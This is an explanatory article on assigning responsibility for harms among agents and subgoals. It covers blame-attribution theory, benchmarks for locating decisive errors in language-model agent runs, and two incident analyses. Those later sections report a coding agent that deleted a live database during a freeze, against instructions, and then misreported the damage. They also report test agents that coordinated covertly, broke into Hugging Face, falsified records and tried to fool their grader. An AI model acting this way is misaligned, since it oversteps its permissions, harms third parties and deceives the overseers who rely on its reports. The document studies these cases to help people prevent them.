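Some harm could remain even if every robot changed its plan, because a robot may be unable to do its job optimally without contributing to the harm. By our definition, the job itself is then responsible, including the requirement to do it optimally, since a slightly slower delivery might have avoided the harm.

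### Reasonable demands that conflict

RECON's charge against the empty robot looks like a flaw that a better formula could remove. But Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that no rule can meet all four of these demands:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole loss, compared with the best the agents could have done.
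- **Symmetry:** agents who contribute equally get equal shares.
- **Invariance:** an agent who contributes nothing gets nothing.
- **Performance monotonicity:** if an agent does better while the others do the same as before, its share doesn't go up.

Their proof uses two agents who each choose action 0, 1 or 2, and who receive a joint reward:

| | Second agent: 0 | Second agent: 1 | Second agent: 2 |
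|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: 0** | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| **First agent: 1** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **First agent: 2** | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose both agents choose 0. They get nothing and could have had 2, so the loss is 2. Either agent could have prevented the loss alone by choosing 2. By symmetry and efficiency, each agent's share of the loss is 1.

Now suppose the first agent chooses 1 instead. The reward rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to 1.1. The second agent can no longer improve anything, because the reward is 0.9 whatever it does, and if the first agent switched to 2, the second agent's 0 would already be good enough. By invariance the second agent's share is 0, so by efficiency the first agent's share is 1.1. The first agent reduced the loss, but its share rose from 1 to 1.1, which breaks the fourth demand.

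Every rule therefore fails at least one of the four demands. The Shapley value, a well-known rule from game theory, blames each agent for the average improvement from correcting it, taken over every possible order of correcting the agents one at a time. It meets the first three demands, so it must fail the fourth. Triantafyllou and colleagues show this in a simulation where one agent can override another's moves. The overriding agent didn't get the lowest blame when it planned with an accurate model of its partner, so it had an incentive to use an inaccurate one.

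A simpler rule, marginal contribution, blames each agent for how much it could have improved the outcome by changing only its own action. It meets every requirement except efficiency, but it is essentially the plain counterfactual test and has the same weakness. In another simulation, four agents all chose the wrong action. When any one of them could have fixed the outcome alone, their combined blame exceeded the whole loss, but when at least two had to change, none of them received any blame.

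Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For every group of agents, it calculates how much the group could have improved and divides that amount equally among the members who can make a difference in at least one group. The total blame it assigns never exceeds the total loss and is usually less. It meets only a weaker form of the fourth demand.

They also suggest that an agent's share of the blame should never be higher just because the investigator lacks information. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Expected blame can violate it. If the cable contractor did intend to work, its correct share is 0, but an investigator who isn't sure might assign it 1/6. Blackstone consistency results in too little blame overall, which can encourage bad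 behaviour.

Which demand to drop depends on what the shares are for. If agents will adjust their behaviour to reduce their shares, performance monotonicity seems the most important to keep. If an engineer only needs to know which robots to change first, ranking them correctly may be enough. RECON ranks them correctly in the corridor example, with both loaded robots ahead of the empty one.

### When a parent's share includes its child's

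These methods mostly divide responsibility among agents or tasks at one level. In a goal tree, one node is the reason for another. All four nodes on the path in the original midnight example therefore pass the counterfactual test, and each has a responsibility of 1. Adding these values would count the same loss four times. Applying the methods to nested subgoals would require several changes.

One option is to change the outcome being explained. The Halpern-Pearl definition can look for causes of any combination of facts, so an investigator can ask what caused "the records were lost or the report wasn't finished by 6 a.m." Cancelling the report no longer prevents this outcome, because it makes the second part true. Only a change that saves the records and still delivers the report on time prevents it, so the test no longer always traces the harm to the top-level goal. If no such change exists,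 the combined outcome has no cause within the plan, and the task itself is responsible.

The variables also have to represent choices between methods, such as running the full query or a smaller one, so the model has to include methods the agent never used.

When the investigator changes a choice high in the tree, the agent must be able to remake the choices below it. Otherwise, the agent in the model might run the smaller query and still delete the archive to free space it no longer needs. The equations therefore have to describe how the agent would replan.

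These changes make the computation harder. Deleting the archive helps finish the report but also destroys the records, so the combined outcome isn't monotone and the faster methods no longer apply.

The shares still overlap, because replanning how to produce the table includes replanning how to free space. We can remove the overlap by assigning each level only the harm that replanning there would prevent beyond what replanning lower down would. Suppose the archive held 4,000 unique records, the least harmful way to free 50 GB would have destroyed 1,000, and a smaller query would have needed no extra space.

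| Where the agent replans | Records lost | Extra records saved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 4,000 | – | – |
| Free 50 GB | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3/4 |
| Produce the sales table | 0 | 1,000 | 1/4 |

The choice of what to delete accounts for three quarters of the losses, and the choice of query accounts for the rest. Of the losses, 3,000 trace to the subgoal "delete the old archive" and 1,000 to the subgoal "free 50 GB".

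This is like the Shapley value, but it corrects the choices in only one order, from the bottom up, so it isn't symmetric. If compression and a smaller query would each have saved every record, the lower choice would get the whole share. That is reasonable for repairing a plan, because changing the lower choice disturbs less of it.

Separate branches have no such order, so for the archive and the key, the investigator would have to average over both orders. In either order, correcting the first branch saves no records and correcting the second saves all of them, so each branch gets a half share. Within each branch, the investigator can then work from the bottom up. The agent has to keep both the archive and the key to save any records, so correcting only one branch would save none, even though each has a half share.

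## Failed runs of language-model agents: finding the decisive step automatically

To apply the Halpern-Pearl definition, an investigator first has to write down what depends on what. For a language-model agent, the investigator usually has only a trajectory, the record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results, which can be more than a hundred steps long. Since 2025, researchers have been trying to get language models to read trajectories and identify the step that went wrong. Almost all of this work concerns runs that gave a wrong answer, so investigators would need to adapt it to trace side effects.

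### Labelling who and when

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems into a dataset called Who&When. In these systems, several language-model agents take turns working on one task. The tasks are questions from the GAIA and AssistantBench benchmarks, which require work such as web browsing, reading files or calculating. For 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team of agents for each question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a team that people designed by hand. Its Orchestrator plans and gives instructions to specialists, such as a WebSurfer that uses a browser.

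A failed run often contains several mistakes, and some make no difference to the outcome. A decisive error is a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. To test whether a mistake is decisive, we imagine replacing it with a correct action, keeping the earlier steps the same and letting the later steps change in response.

In symbols, Z(τ) is 1 if the trajectory τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. If correcting agent i's action at step t would produce the trajectory τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾, then the pair (i, t) is a decisive error when

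Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If a run has more than one decisive error, the label goes to the earliest.

As in a negligence case, we imagine correcting the conduct instead of removing it. But the definition also lets later actions adjust "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes the first real mistake decisive in nearly every failed run, because everything after it is corrected too. The annotators seem to have used more judgement. Zhang and colleagues say they picked the most severe mistakes, and concede that severity can be subjective.

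Three specialists in AI agents each labelled a third of the runs. They named the responsible agent and step, explained the mistake, and marked any label they were unsure about. They then discussed the uncertain labels until they all agreed, and checked one another's work. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. The specialists were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. When they voted on one another's uncertain labels, they disagreed in 9% to 50% of cases, depending on who was checking whom. The final labels are therefore agreed judgements about what a correction would have done.

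### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o, look for the labelled agent and step in three ways:

- All-at-once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step-by-step: the model reads the log from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers mistaken.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

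The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model also had the right answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| All-at-once | 54.3 | 55.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| Step-by-step | 35.2 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| Binary search | 44.1 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 6.9 |

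The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the decisive step was right 14.2% of the time. Both figures are averages over the two kinds of team and over runs where the method was and wasn't given the task's right answer. On the generated teams, reading the whole log at once found the decisive step less often than random guessing would. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found the decisive step close to 0% of the time.

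These scores count only exact matches with the labelled step. If we accept any step within five of it, all-at-once reading scores 43.1% on the Magentic-One runs. An approximate location could still save an engineer a lot of reading.

The model was better at identifying the agent responsible when it was given the whole log, and usually better at identifying the step when it was given the log a piece at a time. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the whole log to choose the agent and then checked only that agent's steps, which raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs to 12.3%. Later methods extend this approach by breaking the log into levels and searching from the top down.

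### How CHIEF searches a log

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, from February 2026, presents one of these methods, called CHIEF. It prompts a language model to do four jobs in turn:

1. **Rebuild the subtasks.** CHIEF looks up two similar questions with worked solutions and uses them as examples for splitting the log into subtasks. It records what each agent observed, thought, did and produced within a subtask, and links any step that uses data from an earlier one.
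2. **Write an expected result for each subtask.** This covers the subtask's goal, what must be true before it starts, what evidence to check, and how to tell whether it succeeded.
3. **Search downwards.** CHIEF works from the last subtask back to the first, comparing what happened with what it expected. Where a subtask fell short, it examines each agent involved, then each step taken by the agents that deviated.
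4. **Separate root causes from inherited errors.** If a step had sound inputs and still went wrong, the error started there. Otherwise, CHIEF looks further back.

The first job produces something close to a goal tree, in which decomposition links connect subtasks to their steps and causal links connect steps when data passes from one to another.

The fourth job is harder when agents get stuck in a loop, because the planner giving instructions and the agent following them may both look at fault. CHIEF checks whether the planner changed its approach after it failed. In one example, the WebSurfer found that version 1 of something was obsolete and returned a link to version 2, but the planner kept sending it back to version 1, so the planner was responsible. In another, the planner asked for a place in a certain area with 24-hour, self-service printing. The WebSurfer ignored the self-service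 condition and made a similar mistake after the planner pointed this out, so the WebSurfer was responsible.

When an error spreads through data, CHIEF looks for the first step that turned good data into bad. It also drops any deviation that a later step corrected.

### The five-minute walk

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* opens with a Magentic-One run that failed because of a condition about a five-minute walk. The Orchestrator marked the task's conditions at step 14, the WebSurfer overlooked them at step 16, and the failure appeared at step 19. The example shows that it can be hard to tell whether the planner left something out or the other agent ignored it.

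What follows is a reconstruction of how CHIEF's four jobs would apply to this run. The wording of the subtask is an assumption.

```
Answer the question
└── Find places that meet every condition
    ├── Step 14: Orchestrator passes on the conditions
    ├── Step 16: WebSurfer searches   (five-minute walk overlooked)
    └── Step 19: the failure shows
```

The expected result for the subtask would be a list of places no more than five minutes' walk away. The actual result doesn't match, so CHIEF would examine the agents and steps inside the subtask. Step 19 looks wrong, but it relied on results from step 16, so the error started earlier. At step 16, the WebSurfer's instruction included the walking limit, but the WebSurfer returned results without applying it. No later step corrected this, so step 16 is the decisive error. If the instruction had left out the limit, the WebSurfer would have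 done what it was told, and CHIEF would have continued tracing back to step 14.

Subgoals inherit conditions from the goals above them, but here one condition was not passed down. A side effect can arise in the same way. Suppose the person who ordered the sales report had asked the midnight agent to keep all customer records, and the agent had delegated freeing disk space to a second agent. If the second agent deleted the archive, we would need to know whether it had received the instruction to keep the records.

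### What each part of CHIEF adds

When given the correct answer to the question, CHIEF identified the decisive step in 29.31% of the Magentic-One runs and 52.00% of the generated-team runs. Without the answer, it scored 29.31% and 45.60%. Another method, FAMAS, scored higher on the Magentic-One runs, at 41.38%. FAMAS runs the same task repeatedly and looks for statistical differences between the runs, which takes nearly eight times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as CHIEF.

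An ablation study removes parts of a system to find out how much each contributes. The table gives CHIEF's step accuracy with different parts in use.

| Parts in use | Magentic-One | Generated teams |
|---|---|---|
| None (all-at-once reading) | 5.17 | 13.49 |
| Subtasks and links | 18.96 | 24.60 |
| Subtasks, links and expected results | 22.41 | 34.12 |
| Subtasks, links and root-cause checks | 22.41 | 26.98 |
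| Everything | 29.31 | 52.00 |

Rebuilding the subtasks more than tripled the score on the longer runs but lowered the model's accuracy at naming the agent from 50.00% to 37.93%. On the generated teams, adding expected results raised step accuracy by about 10 points and adding root-cause checks raised it by about 2, but adding both raised it by 27. The root-cause checks seem to need a short list of candidate steps, which the expected results supply.

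### Why the published scores don't line up

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that searches from coarse to fine. Before reading the steps, FALAT writes down how the task should go, based on the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer. This is sensible because later steps can look reasonable once an early mistake has gone unnoticed.

FALAT then cuts the log into stretches of equal length, summarises each at two levels of detail, and marks suspicious steps. It classifies how each suspicious step relates to later ones, which may, for example, build on a mistake, correct it, or turn it into a different one. FALAT keeps at most three candidates and assesses whether fixing each would recover the expected answer. Finally, it compares the chosen step with the two steps on either side, in case it settled too early on a plausible candidate.

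Rafi and colleagues also ran CHIEF themselves, using the same three language models as for FALAT. The table compares step accuracy.

| Who ran it | Method | Language model | Magentic-One | Generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF's designers, with the answer | CHIEF | DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 29.31 | 52.00 |
| CHIEF's designers, without the answer | CHIEF | DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 29.31 | 45.60 |
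| Rafi and colleagues | CHIEF | DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.3 | 30.0 |
| Rafi and colleagues | CHIEF | MiniMax 2.5 | 17.0 | 37.3 |
| Rafi and colleagues | CHIEF | GPT-5.4-Mini | 13.8 | 27.0 |
| Rafi and colleagues | FALAT | DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.1 | 38.0 |
| Rafi and colleagues | FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 25.9 | 46.0 |
| Rafi and colleagues | FALAT | GPT-5.4-Mini | 22.2 | 42.0 |

FALAT's best scores, 29.1% and 46.0%, come from different language models. They nearly match the scores CHIEF's designers report without the answer, but are far above what Rafi and colleagues got from CHIEF.

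The biggest puzzle is CHIEF's score on the Magentic-One runs, which was 29.31% in one paper and 10.3% in the other, though both used DeepSeek V3.2. Access to the right answer can't explain the gap, since CHIEF's designers got the same score without it. But they ran the model in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, while Rafi and colleagues don't specify a mode. The choice of model clearly matters, since step accuracy on the generated teams ranged from 32.53% to 52.00% across the six models that CHIEF's designers tried. They also suggest that their prompts may suit some models better than others. Researchers also naturally put more effort into getting their own method to work than a rival's.

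The Magentic-One set is also small, with 58 runs, so each run changes a score by 1.7 percentage points, and a score of 29% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. We can't tell from these figures which method is better at finding the decisive step in long runs. Both papers support breaking up the log, because removing FALAT's levels of summary lowered its step accuracy more than removing any other part did, by 10.3 points on the generated teams and 5.0 on Magentic-One.

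This is weaker evidence for goal trees than it may seem. FALAT's stretches are all the same length, so they can start or end in the middle of a subgoal. Breaking up a long log could help a language model find a mistake even if the pieces don't correspond to the agent's subgoals.

### Running it again

CHIEF and FALAT both use a language model to predict what would have happened after a correction. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the correction and runs the system again. A second language model reads the failed run, any error messages and the right answer. Starting with the first step, it proposes a small correction that doesn't give away the solution, and the system continues from there. If the run still fails, the model moves on to the next step. *AgenTracer* labels the first step whose correction leads to success as the decisive one.

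They also create failures on purpose. They take a successful run, corrupt one randomly chosen step, and let the system continue. If the run then fails, they label the corrupted step as the decisive one. They used the more than 2,000 labelled runs from both techniques to train a small language model, rewarding it for naming the right agent and a step close to the right one. When given the task's correct answer, the model found the decisive step in 20.68% of the Magentic-One runs and 42.86% of the generated-team runs in Who&When. Without the answer, its score on the generated-team runs fell to 37.30%.

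In one example, agents had to find which region sold the most infant formula in the first quarter of 2024 and wrongly answered "North". An untrained version of the small model attributed the failure to a coding error at step 6. The trained model attributed it to step 2, where a web agent had fetched a file with the wrong date. Evidence of that mistake appeared only at step 11.

A replayed run may succeed by luck, because language models don't always respond the same way twice. The search stops at the first success, so luck tends to move the label towards the start of the run. A correction can have the same effect if it contains a hint that helps with the rest of the run.

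*Causal Agent Replay* (June 2026) accounts for chance by resampling a step and measuring how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. It uses the Shapley value for steps that interact. The paper validates the method on synthetic cases with known causes, and these cases are probably tidier than real trajectories.

Replay is the easiest technique in this section to adapt to side effects, because the investigator can check for any outcome, including whether the records survived. But the investigator would need a copy of the server as it was at midnight, including the archive. Rerunning the agent on the live server could destroy something else.

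### What full records changed

Who&When logs contain what the agents produced, but not everything they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, developers couldn't reliably identify the decisive step from outputs alone. In the five-minute walk example, if the log leaves out the instructions that the WebSurfer received, we can't tell whether it ignored the condition or never saw it.

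Chen and colleagues presented TraceElephant, a benchmark with fuller records, at the ACL conference in July 2026. It contains 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent teams, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, which is a single agent that repairs software. Each record includes the agent's full input at every step, the results from its tools, and the design of the system. The benchmark also includes the software needed to rerun the system. The table gives the accuracy of an agent that searches these records, with some of them removed.

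| Records available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 30% |
| All except the system's design and settings | 57% | 23% |
| All except the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Giving the diagnosing agent full records raised its accuracy in identifying the decisive step from 17% to 30%. Letting it replay suspicious steps raised accuracy to 33.3%. It still named the wrong step two times in three, even with full records and the task's correct answer.

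Planners and orchestrators caused 18% to 29% of the failures, often by breaking the task down badly or choosing the wrong agent. These mistakes most resemble a badly chosen subgoal, and they may be among the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, where failures tend to start early, accuracy in finding the decisive step was only 8% when it came early in the run, compared with 19% in the middle and 52% late in the run. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad early decision may not show until something built on it fails.

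TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake, the mistake was still recoverable, so the decisive step is the one where that agent missed it. In the five-minute-walk run, the decisive error is step 16 if nobody was supposed to check the WebSurfer's results, but a later step if the Orchestrator was. The annotators' agreement was 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for components, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

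*ReCast* (October 2026) tests its method on 175 runs from the TraceElephant benchmark. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (August 2026) avoids disputed labels by causing the faults deliberately. It introduces AgentChaosBench, which has 275 controlled runs across five systems. Its ten kinds of fault include broken tools, corrupted tool output and bypassed guardrails. Each faulty run is paired with a fault-free run on the same input, so an investigator can compare the two.

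### When the run succeeds and still does harm

The midnight agent delivered its report on time, so by these definitions its run contains no decisive error. Who&When left out successful runs, and TraceElephant labels only the 220 failures among its 380 runs. If SWE-Agent repairs one fault and breaks a feature that no test covers, the run counts as a success. CHIEF would also miss the midnight agent's harm, because the expected result for "free 50 GB" would be 50 GB of free space, which the agent achieved.

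As with the Halpern-Pearl definition, an investigator could instead count the run as failed if the records were lost or the report was late. The same methods then apply, but they identify a step in time rather than the level in the goal tree that we want.

Suppose the agent chose the full query, found that the disk was full, and then deleted the archive. A correction may replace the full query with another query, or the deletion with another way of freeing space. The table compares the labels from the two benchmarks with the responsible subgoal.

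| What would have worked | Earliest decisive error (Who&When) | Point of no return (TraceElephant) | Responsible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression or a smaller query | Choosing the full query | Deleting the archive | Delete the old archive |
| Only compression | Deleting the archive | Deleting the archive | Delete the old archive |
| Only a smaller query | Choosing the full query | Deleting the archive | Free 50 GB |
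| Neither | No step | Before the first step | Finish the sales report by 6 a.m. |

In the first row, the earliest-error rule picks the choice of query, although the agent could have kept the full query and compressed some log files. Agents often make their broad decisions first, so this rule tends to place the fault too high. The point-of-no-return rule tends to place it too low. The records were safe until the agent deleted them, so that rule picks the deletion even when every way of freeing space would have destroyed records.

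A better rule for this example is to pick the latest step that could have been corrected without changing the subgoal it served. In the first two rows, that step is the deletion, because freeing 50 GB another way would have spared the records. In the third row, it is the choice of query, because another query would still have produced the sales table. These are the places to revise the plan. The rule works here because the agent decided from the top down. If an agent deletes files first and chooses its query afterwards, the investigator should choose the step by its level in the tree instead of its order.

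Testing one correction at a time can also miss harms with two sufficient causes, such as deleting both the archive and its encryption key. FALAT's definition allows for this because it is based on the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough to prevent the failure. In practice, Rafi and colleagues mostly search for a single step, to match the labels in Who&When.

An investigator who goes by level needs the agent's own goal tree, which may differ from the one CHIEF builds. CHIEF models its subtasks on worked solutions to similar questions and has access to the right answer while it splits up the log, so its tree may describe a sensible way to do the task that the agent never had in mind. CHIEF also requires each subtask to cover an unbroken stretch of the log, which rules out plans that switch back and forth between subgoals, such as the shortest solution to the three-block problem.

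Its tree also has no branches for methods the agent didn't use. The expected result for a subtask describes what success would look like, but not other ways to achieve it.

None of the benchmarks described here labels the subgoal behind a harmful side effect. Who&When and TraceElephant label an agent or component and a step, and AgentChaosBench labels the type and location of a fault. Someone building a benchmark that labels subgoals could cause failures deliberately, as AgenTracer does. They could give an agent a task with one harmful and one harmless method at a chosen level of the goal tree, and keep the runs in which the agent picked the harmful one. They would know the responsible subgoal in advance because they would have chosen the agent's alternatives.

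## A deleted database and the Hugging Face breach: naming the subgoal after a real incident

After a real incident, unlike in a benchmark, an investigator has to reconstruct the agent's plan and the alternatives to it, and much of the evidence is what the agent wrote. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and then gave its user a partly false account of the damage. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators could read what the agents wrote as they worked, but still gave different accounts of what the agents were trying to do.

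### A database deleted during a freeze

Replit is a service where people build software by telling a language-model agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025. Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that he worked with the agent for nine days on a front end for a database of business contacts, then told it to freeze the code. He had also told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

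The agent deleted the live database anyway. Lemkin wrote in a post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, that he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages the day before and made them much better, and that the agent then deleted the database. Most of the story depends on his posts and screenshots, but *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Replit's chief executive did respond to it. Replit later recovered the data.

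Lemkin then questioned the agent, beginning with "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" (Tom's Hardware). In the screenshots that SFist (2025) describes, the agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked". The table compares the agent's statements with the other evidence.

| What the agent told Lemkin | Other evidence |
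|---|---|
| It had ignored his instructions | Matches Lemkin's account of what he had told it |
| It had panicked | None either way |
| Nobody could recover the data | False, because Replit recovered it |
| Various reports and user data | Lemkin says the agent made them up |

Lemkin could have checked the third statement at the time. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes, but Lemkin seems to have believed the agent. An investigator who also believed it would have recorded a permanent loss and might have overlooked the simplest repair.

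The problem with "I panicked" is less obvious. Panic would be a cause of the deletion, but it doesn't explain what the agent was trying to achieve, so the series of "Why?" questions stops before it reaches a subgoal. Lemkin's question also contained most of the answer. A language model writes its reply from the conversation so far, which already included his accusation and anger, so the reply may reflect those more than the deletion itself.

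That leaves a gap in the middle of the goal tree:

```
Build a front end for the contacts database    (documented)
└── Some subgoal that involved the database    (inferred)
    └── Delete the live database   (documented; contacts lost)
```

We can only guess what the missing subgoal was. Perhaps the agent was adapting the database to the pages it had just rewritten. It could have done that on a copy, so the deletion itself would be responsible for the loss. Or perhaps it wanted to clear out records it thought were test data. If those were the real contacts, clearing them out meant losing them, so that subgoal would be responsible. On either guess, the top goal isn't responsible, since a front end can display contacts without destroying them.

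Breaking the freeze was a separate harm. Adapting the live database would have broken it even if the agent had lost no data. So if the agent set out to change the live database that day, that subgoal is responsible for breaking the freeze, whatever method the agent used. Giving the agent a copy to work on would protect the contacts. To protect the freeze, someone would have to remove the agent's ability to make changes until Lemkin lifted the freeze, because the agent had already ignored an instruction.

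### What the OpenAI agents wanted from Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a practice program with a known weakness, and the agent must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The instructions ruled out other approaches. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of runs of these tasks. It meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages. Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the attack spread rapidly on 11 July.

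Early accounts treated the attack as a search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass, and The Decoder wrote that they had broken in to steal solutions. In August, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research judged instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

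The reason is that the agents misunderstood how the test was scored. Some ExploitGym tasks, about 30% to 40% by its creators' estimate, are impossible because the specified weakness can't lead to the flag. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

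The two readings give different goal trees:

```
IF THE AGENTS WANTED TO UNDERSTAND THE SCORER
Get a passing score
├── Get the flag   (already done)
└── Make the scorer accept the flag
    └── Find out how the scorer works
        └── Search Hugging Face's private data   (breach)

IF THE AGENTS WANTED SOLUTIONS
Get a passing score
└── Find somebody else's solution
    └── Search Hugging Face's private data   (breach)
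```

Wijk and colleagues had language-model agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every motive each one expressed.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
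| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly every agent had both of the first two motives, so the tags alone can't settle the question. The same analysis assigned each agent a primary motive. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of attempts. Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. They also think these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer.

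The agents' behaviour is stronger evidence. They already had their flags and still attacked Hugging Face, so by the garage test they weren't attacking it to get the flag. This doesn't rule out that they wanted a proper solution, which would have satisfied the check they imagined. But many of them were already very confident that their task had no proper solution.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives solutions more weight and calls looking them up online "a primary driver" of the incident. It adds that reasoning about the grader often kept agents working on Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. The two accounts may partly describe different stages. OpenAI reports that on 8 July agents were already asking one another for public material on Hugging Face related to the tests. The agent that started the search for Hugging Face credentials on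 9 July had noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. The sample of 100 covers agents that joined two days later. By then the group had spent most of those two days trying to fool the scorer.

I therefore think METR's reading is more likely for the agents that joined at the peak, but I wouldn't draw a conclusion about what started the search.

The choice between the two readings affects the repair. Neither reading makes "get a passing score" responsible for the breach, because an agent could have passed by submitting its flag. The agents believed they could not pass that way, but an option still counts even if an agent overlooks it.

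| | If they wanted to understand the scorer | If they wanted solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible subgoal | Find out how the scorer works | Find somebody else's solution |
| A repair that fits | Train agents not to plan around the scorer | Keep solutions where agents can't find them |
| A repair that misses | Lock away the answers | Explain the scorer |

The first column is based on the assumption that the agents had no harmless way to learn how OpenAI's scorer worked. The public paper and code described a different version, and agents couldn't test the scorer by submitting an answer because that ended their run. Telling them how it worked would have removed this reason to attack Hugging Face, but they could then have cheated by handing in their flags.

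The cheating is a separate harm. When a task is impossible, the cheating traces to the top-level goal, "get a passing score", because no agent could achieve that goal honestly. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. It now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which would give an agent with an impossible task an honest way to do well.

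OpenAI also plans more graders that assess how an agent completed a task. If METR's reading is right, adding these graders alone could backfire, because the agents spent days trying to fool a nonexistent check of exactly this kind. The graders make more sense combined with a reward for stopping.

### How far to trust what an agent writes

The motives in the table come from the agents' written reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts. This is better evidence than the Replit agent's apology because the agents wrote it at the time and apparently not for an audience. They were keen to falsify their records to fool the scorer, but a search of the transcripts found no sign that they shaped their reasoning to fool it too. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. Many wrote openly that Hugging Face was out of bounds and carried on.

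A model's reasoning can still leave out what drove its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this on models that are now long out of date. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a second experiment, a model learned to earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. It did so more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

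A hint can change a multiple-choice answer without any planning, but agents can hardly run an attack over several days without writing some of the plan down. So the reasoning in the Hugging Face transcripts is probably a good guide to what the agents were doing. In support of this, OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The reasoning may be a poorer guide to why an agent preferred one plan to another, which is what the 60% and 30% figures are meant to measure.

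Investigators may have less of an agent's reasoning to read in future. In September 2026, OpenAI said that reasoning had become harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

The record of what the agents did is also flawed. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contain results that an agent falsified. Wijk and colleagues found only cases that were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts are also missing a little of the agent's activity.

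The three researchers had only six days at OpenAI and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not say explicitly that an agent had behaved deceptively. Its counts also depend on how strictly it applies a category. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in altering their transcripts, while looser searches had put the figure at around 50%. The figures of 97 and 89 could shift in the same way. Language models also struggle with the simpler task of finding the step where a run went wrong.

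Researchers could have tested the motive more directly by rerunning some of the agents in a sealed copy of the environment, telling half of them exactly how the scorer worked, and checking whether those agents still went looking for Hugging Face's data. But neither METR's researchers nor OpenAI's own could query the model behind about 95% of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away.

### Subgoals that arrive by message

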